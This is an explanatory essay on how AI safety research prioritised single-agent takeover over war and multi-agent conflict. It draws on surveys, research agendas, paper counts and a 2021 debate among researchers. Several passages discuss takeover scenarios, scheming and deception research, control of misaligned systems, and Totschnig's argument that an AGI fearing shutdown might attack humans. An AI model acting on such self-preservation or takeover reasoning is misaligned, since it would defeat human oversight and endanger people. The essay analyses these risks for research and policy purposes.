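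### What researchers thought would go wrong

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). They wrote to 135 people, mostly at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied.

| Scenario | What happens |
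|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking AI | Several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, leave humans extinct or powerless |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue targets that are easy to measure, and humans permanently lose some influence |
| War | Humans fight a war that AI has made worse |
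| Misuse | Someone deliberately misuses AI outside such a war |

The second and third scenarios come from Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". (Medians need not add up to 100%.) By this measure, respondents thought war about as likely a cause as takeover by a superintelligence. Yet Clarke and colleagues say the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others. 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate of that scenario since their first year in the field, though some may have done so only because they had come to expect another catastrophe first.

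This is the best evidence that attention did not follow researchers' own estimates, but it is not very solid. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Clarke and colleagues acknowledged in replies to readers that the scenarios were not clearly separate and that the instructions should have defined an AI catastrophe better.

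In the survey, "war" also meant only war between humans. Anyone worried about a war between humans and AI systems, or among AI systems, had to put it under influence-seeking AI or "other scenarios", so the survey can't show how likely respondents thought those wars were.

Most other surveys have no questions about causes. The Debrief reports that in recent surveys, 38% to 51% of leading AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, but these figures don't specify how it would happen. The 2026 poll of 272 experts did have a category for risks from groups of agents, but that category is much broader than war.

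### What researchers worked on

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sort research by the number of humans giving instructions and the number of AI systems receiving them. Their labels list the number of humans first. A single/single problem is how to get one system to do what one person wants. A multi/multi problem involves several people or institutions, each with their own AI systems. A company or government counts as a single human if it is united enough to act like one.

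A later research agenda compared itself with five earlier ones, published between 2014 and 2018, and found that four did not directly address systems serving more than one person or institution. But none of the five directly discussed existential risk. They show that researchers were used to studying one system with one user, not that they were preoccupied with takeover.

Later in 2020, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch gave ten areas scores out of 10 for how much they help prevent existential catastrophe and for how neglected they were. He called the scores "entirely subjective".

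| Research area | Humans / AI systems | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability in unfamiliar conditions | none / one | 1 | 3 |
| Theory of what agents are | none / one | 3 | 8 |
| Training several agents together | none / several | 2 | 4 |
| Learning people's preferences | one / one | 1 | 1 |
| Human–robot interaction | one / one | 6 | 4 |
| Avoiding side effects | one / one | 4 | 5 |
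| Interpretability (how models work inside) | one / one | 8 | 6 |
| Fairness | several / one | 6 | 3 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's wishes) | several / one | 7 | 5 |
| Accountability | several / several | 8 | 7 |

Critch wrote that importance and neglect both tend to rise with the number of parties. His scores support only the claim about importance. The four areas with several humans or several AI systems average 5.75 for helpfulness, compared with 3.8 for the other six. The averages for neglect are nearly the same, at 4.75 and 4.5. However, a popular area may still contain little work on existential risk, as Critch says of fairness research.

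He gave a low helpfulness score to training several agents together because he expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast-moving machines. He thought the most useful projects would teach separately trained agents to cooperate under competition, since this could prevent conflicts that harm bystanders. But the same skill might help machines work together without humans.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, 19 were about interpretability, and none was mainly about multi-agent safety.

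That zero results partly from the method. Delaney and colleagues put each paper in a single category and searched titles for certain words, so they missed DeepMind's *Melting Pot*, a set of tests for cooperation among agents. They acknowledge that the count understates the companies' work. They also found no papers on controlling untrusted AI systems, that is, on keeping a misaligned system from doing harm. If the companies were neglecting war because they were focused on takeover, one would expect more papers on control.

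A broader count of papers at three large machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 shows the same pattern. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract. Of 2,328 safety papers, 45 were mainly about multi-agent safety and 657 about interpretability. Only 34 were about scheming and deception by AI systems, which are central to many takeover stories. These figures are a rough guide because much safety research never reaches these conferences. They suggest that technical researchers mostly studied properties of individual models, and that takeover was more dominant in stories about what could go wrong than in experiments.

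### Reasons that could justify the priority

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky described the original takeover scenarios, and in the best-known version one system rapidly pulls far ahead of everyone else. If AI made research 100 times as fast, a developer with a one-year lead would have the equivalent of a century's lead at today's pace. But if rivals' research and their ability to copy the leader sped up just as much, a one-year lead would be as hard to gain as a century's lead is now. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, so it was reasonable to take the possibility of such a large lead seriously.

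Anyone who worried about a runaway lead in AI also had reason to study war, because other countries might attack to prevent it.

If one AI system becomes far more powerful than any rival, it doesn't need to bargain, so researchers would do better to work on its goals before then. This argument is good when a system reaches that level before anyone can fight it, but it doesn't cover the period beforehand or a world in which rivals keep up.

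Alignment also looked like a precondition for everything else. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that getting a system to do what even one person wants is still hard in many areas. A developer who can't get a system to follow its owner's instructions can hardly get it to follow a treaty between ten governments. That is a reason to start with alignment, but not to postpone everything else. For example, the trade that Salib and Goldstein propose is meant for systems whose alignment has already failed.

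Some researchers expected very capable AI systems to be good at avoiding wars among themselves. Clifton and colleagues credit Allan Dafoe with naming this the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". If the hypothesis is right, wars among AI systems deserve less attention, though it has little bearing on wars between humans. If such systems joined forces against humans, it would be a sensible simplification to treat them as one agent, as takeover stories do.

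### Reasons that only explain it

Single-agent takeover also received more attention for reasons that aren't evidence of which danger is greater. One is what people remembered from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Clarke and colleagues named one scenario after the book because they believed it was the one most readers remembered, but they thought this had probably been a mistake, since the book describes many scenarios. Nearly all the alternatives had become prominent only in the four years or so before they published their results.

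Single models are also easier to test. Ten models from ten developers form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and testing these combinations may require rival companies to work together. Delaney and colleagues point out that this could raise antitrust concerns and that companies may not want to discuss trade secrets with competitors.

Companies also have weaker incentives to work on multi-agent safety. People can blame a developer if its model causes harm, but if harm arises from several companies' models interacting, it may be unclear whom to blame or how to write a rule against it. A company can therefore gain less by preventing such harm, which gives people outside the companies more reason to work on it. Delaney and colleagues conclude that multi-agent safety may progress slowly without money or effort from governments, charities or universities.

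Academic boundaries probably mattered as well. Political scientists studied war between states and computer scientists studied the behaviour of AI systems, so a war between humans and AI systems fell outside both fields. Fearon published his explanation of war in 1995, and Goldstein's paper applied it to humans and AI about 30 years later. The paper claims to be the first careful analysis of whether the two will go to war, and one of its stated aims is to connect research on war with AI safety. In the meantime, political scientists had no AI systems to study that could go to war with humans, but safety researchers could have used Fearon's theory.

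A small group of researchers, including those at the Center on Long-Term Risk, specialized in conflict among AI systems. Clifton and colleagues note that the case for this work is stronger for people whose priority is preventing vast suffering. Researchers more concerned with extinction had less reason to work on it, because they could expect a misaligned AI to cause extinction whether or not it fought anyone.

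### The argument for alignment at the margin

Even if conflict has been neglected, the next researcher shouldn't necessarily work on it. Critch, Christiano and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued about this in 2021, in comments on Critch's story of the production web.

Shah thought the story required failures of both alignment and coordination, and that fixing either would make it implausible. His best guess was that further technical research would do more good on intent alignment. But he thought the difference was small for any one person, and that which topic interested them mattered more.

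The disagreement depends on whether extra researchers would reduce the risk more by working on alignment or on coordination. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if both fail, and each independently has a 50% chance of failing. The risk is then 25%, and halving either chance would halve it, so a new researcher should choose whichever chance is easier to reduce. If each doubling of the number of researchers cuts a problem's chance of failure by a tenth, five more people would cut it by a tenth in a field of five, but by less than 1% in a field of 100.

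This favours the neglected problem if research on it works equally well, but Christiano doubted that it does. He agreed that better cooperation would help humanity deal with many dangers, including extinction. But he expected reasonably aligned AI systems to face much the same coordination problems as people, so he thought improving coordination among existing people and institutions was generally more valuable than technical work on multi-agent training or computational social choice.

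Critch replied that he wasn't asking anyone to stop working on alignment. He objected that almost everyone concerned about existential risk worked on it and almost nobody on cooperation. Christiano answered, with some justification, that Critch's earlier ranking had gone further. In it, Critch had rated research on learning people's preferences 1 out of 10 for helpfulness and described contributions to alignment as generally unhelpful too.

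By the end, Critch and Shah held similar views. Critch accepted Shah's point about personal interest and described the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment, which would take skill at both cooperation and alignment to solve. However, they were discussing a catastrophe that happens only if both fail. Better alignment would not prevent a war between two governments with obedient AI systems, which requires only a failure to cooperate.

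### The case against waiting

Critch also objected to putting alignment first because progress on it may bring other dangers closer. Companies can sell a system sooner if it does what customers want, and governments then have less time to agree on how to limit its use. He expected advertisers and technology companies to pay for research on preferences anyway, since they profit from it.

Critch believed that technical work could make regulation easier. A company can dismiss a proposed rule as impossible if the methods for meeting it are ten years away, but it can't do so as easily if they already exist. By this argument, researchers should work out how rival AI systems could avoid conflict before any government demands it.

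The alternative is to solve alignment and rely on diplomacy for the rest. Critch and Krueger cite a hopeful precedent, the Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They also cite the First World War, when generals had machine guns and poison gas but had not adapted their tactics to them. They recommend preparing for the worse of these precedents, without trying to predict which one AI will follow.

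They also doubt that a world with one powerful system and one owner would last. Outsiders would want a share of control, and other laboratories would try to build their own systems. The owners might disagree about how to use the system, and they could make money by selling copies. If this is right, solving the single/single problem would soon create a multi/multi one, and fourteen years might be far too long to wait for a treaty.

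Goldstein wants to prepare for the failure of alignment by designing institutions that give AI systems reasons to cooperate whatever their goals are, an approach he calls cultural alignment. He thinks peace among humans rests on a fragile set of customs and institutions that took a long time to evolve, and he worries that engineers will create AI agents without knowing much about them. The institutions he proposes would lose much of their value once AI systems became strong enough to ignore them, so they can't replace work on the systems' goals.

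The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig makes a more radical criticism in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (2023; journal version 2025). He describes a situation in which humanity and an AGI are each vulnerable to the other, which could lead to all-out war. He argues that thinkers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky have neglected the possibility that an AGI would see humans as a threat to its existence and try to eliminate them. In that case, searching for ways to control it might cause the catastrophe that control is supposed to prevent.

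The charge of neglect seems too strong. Bostrom had already argued that an AI system with almost any goal would benefit from more power and independence, and Goldstein cites him to explain why AI systems would come into conflict with humans. Totschnig's stronger point is that humans and AI systems are vulnerable to each other. An AI system that humans can still destroy has a motive to attack that an invulnerable one lacks. Fear of being shut down could turn such a system hostile, as in Saklakov's model.

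Totschnig's argument doesn't imply that humans should give up control, because control is necessary when a system would not otherwise cooperate. But control is dangerous if it frightens a system that would have cooperated, and developers can't yet tell these systems apart. The argument is therefore a reason to study how control looks to an AI system, and perhaps to prefer methods that don't threaten the system with deletion.

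### From agendas to experiments

Critch and Krueger's agenda came out in June 2020. Dafoe and colleagues published theirs on cooperative AI the same year, and one of their examples was a collision between self-driving cars that failed to cooperate. Work in this field generally tries to help agents cooperate better without changing what they want, which suits a world where their owners have opposed interests. DeepMind released the first version of *Melting Pot* in 2021. By 2023, the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Dafoe, who was by then at Google DeepMind, so leading companies were more interested in the subject than their publications suggest.

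The Foundation's long report on multi-agent risks followed in 2025. By then, researchers could use existing language models as players, and most of the bargaining games and nuclear simulations described earlier date from 2026. The theory has also become more specific. The 2020 agendas listed problems to work on, and Goldstein, Mohseni and others have since set out conditions under which humans and AI systems would fight or would lose from peace. Some researchers now study these questions, but the work remains a small part of AI safety.

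Model testing seems to have changed less. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving relied mainly on scores from testing each model separately, and the nuclear benchmark tested the advice of one model at a time. Payne's simulations and *CoopEval* had models from rival developers play against each other, but these were research projects, not checks that a model had to pass before release.

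Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take more interest as they sold more agents, because customers will want agents that can deal with other companies' agents. That demand should encourage companies to test whether agents can complete a purchase or share a road, but it gives them less reason to test what two rival agents do when one threatens the other, or when both think they have one last chance to act. An outside evaluator could run those tests without the companies sharing secrets with each other. METR has worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but it would need permission from both to test their unreleased models together.
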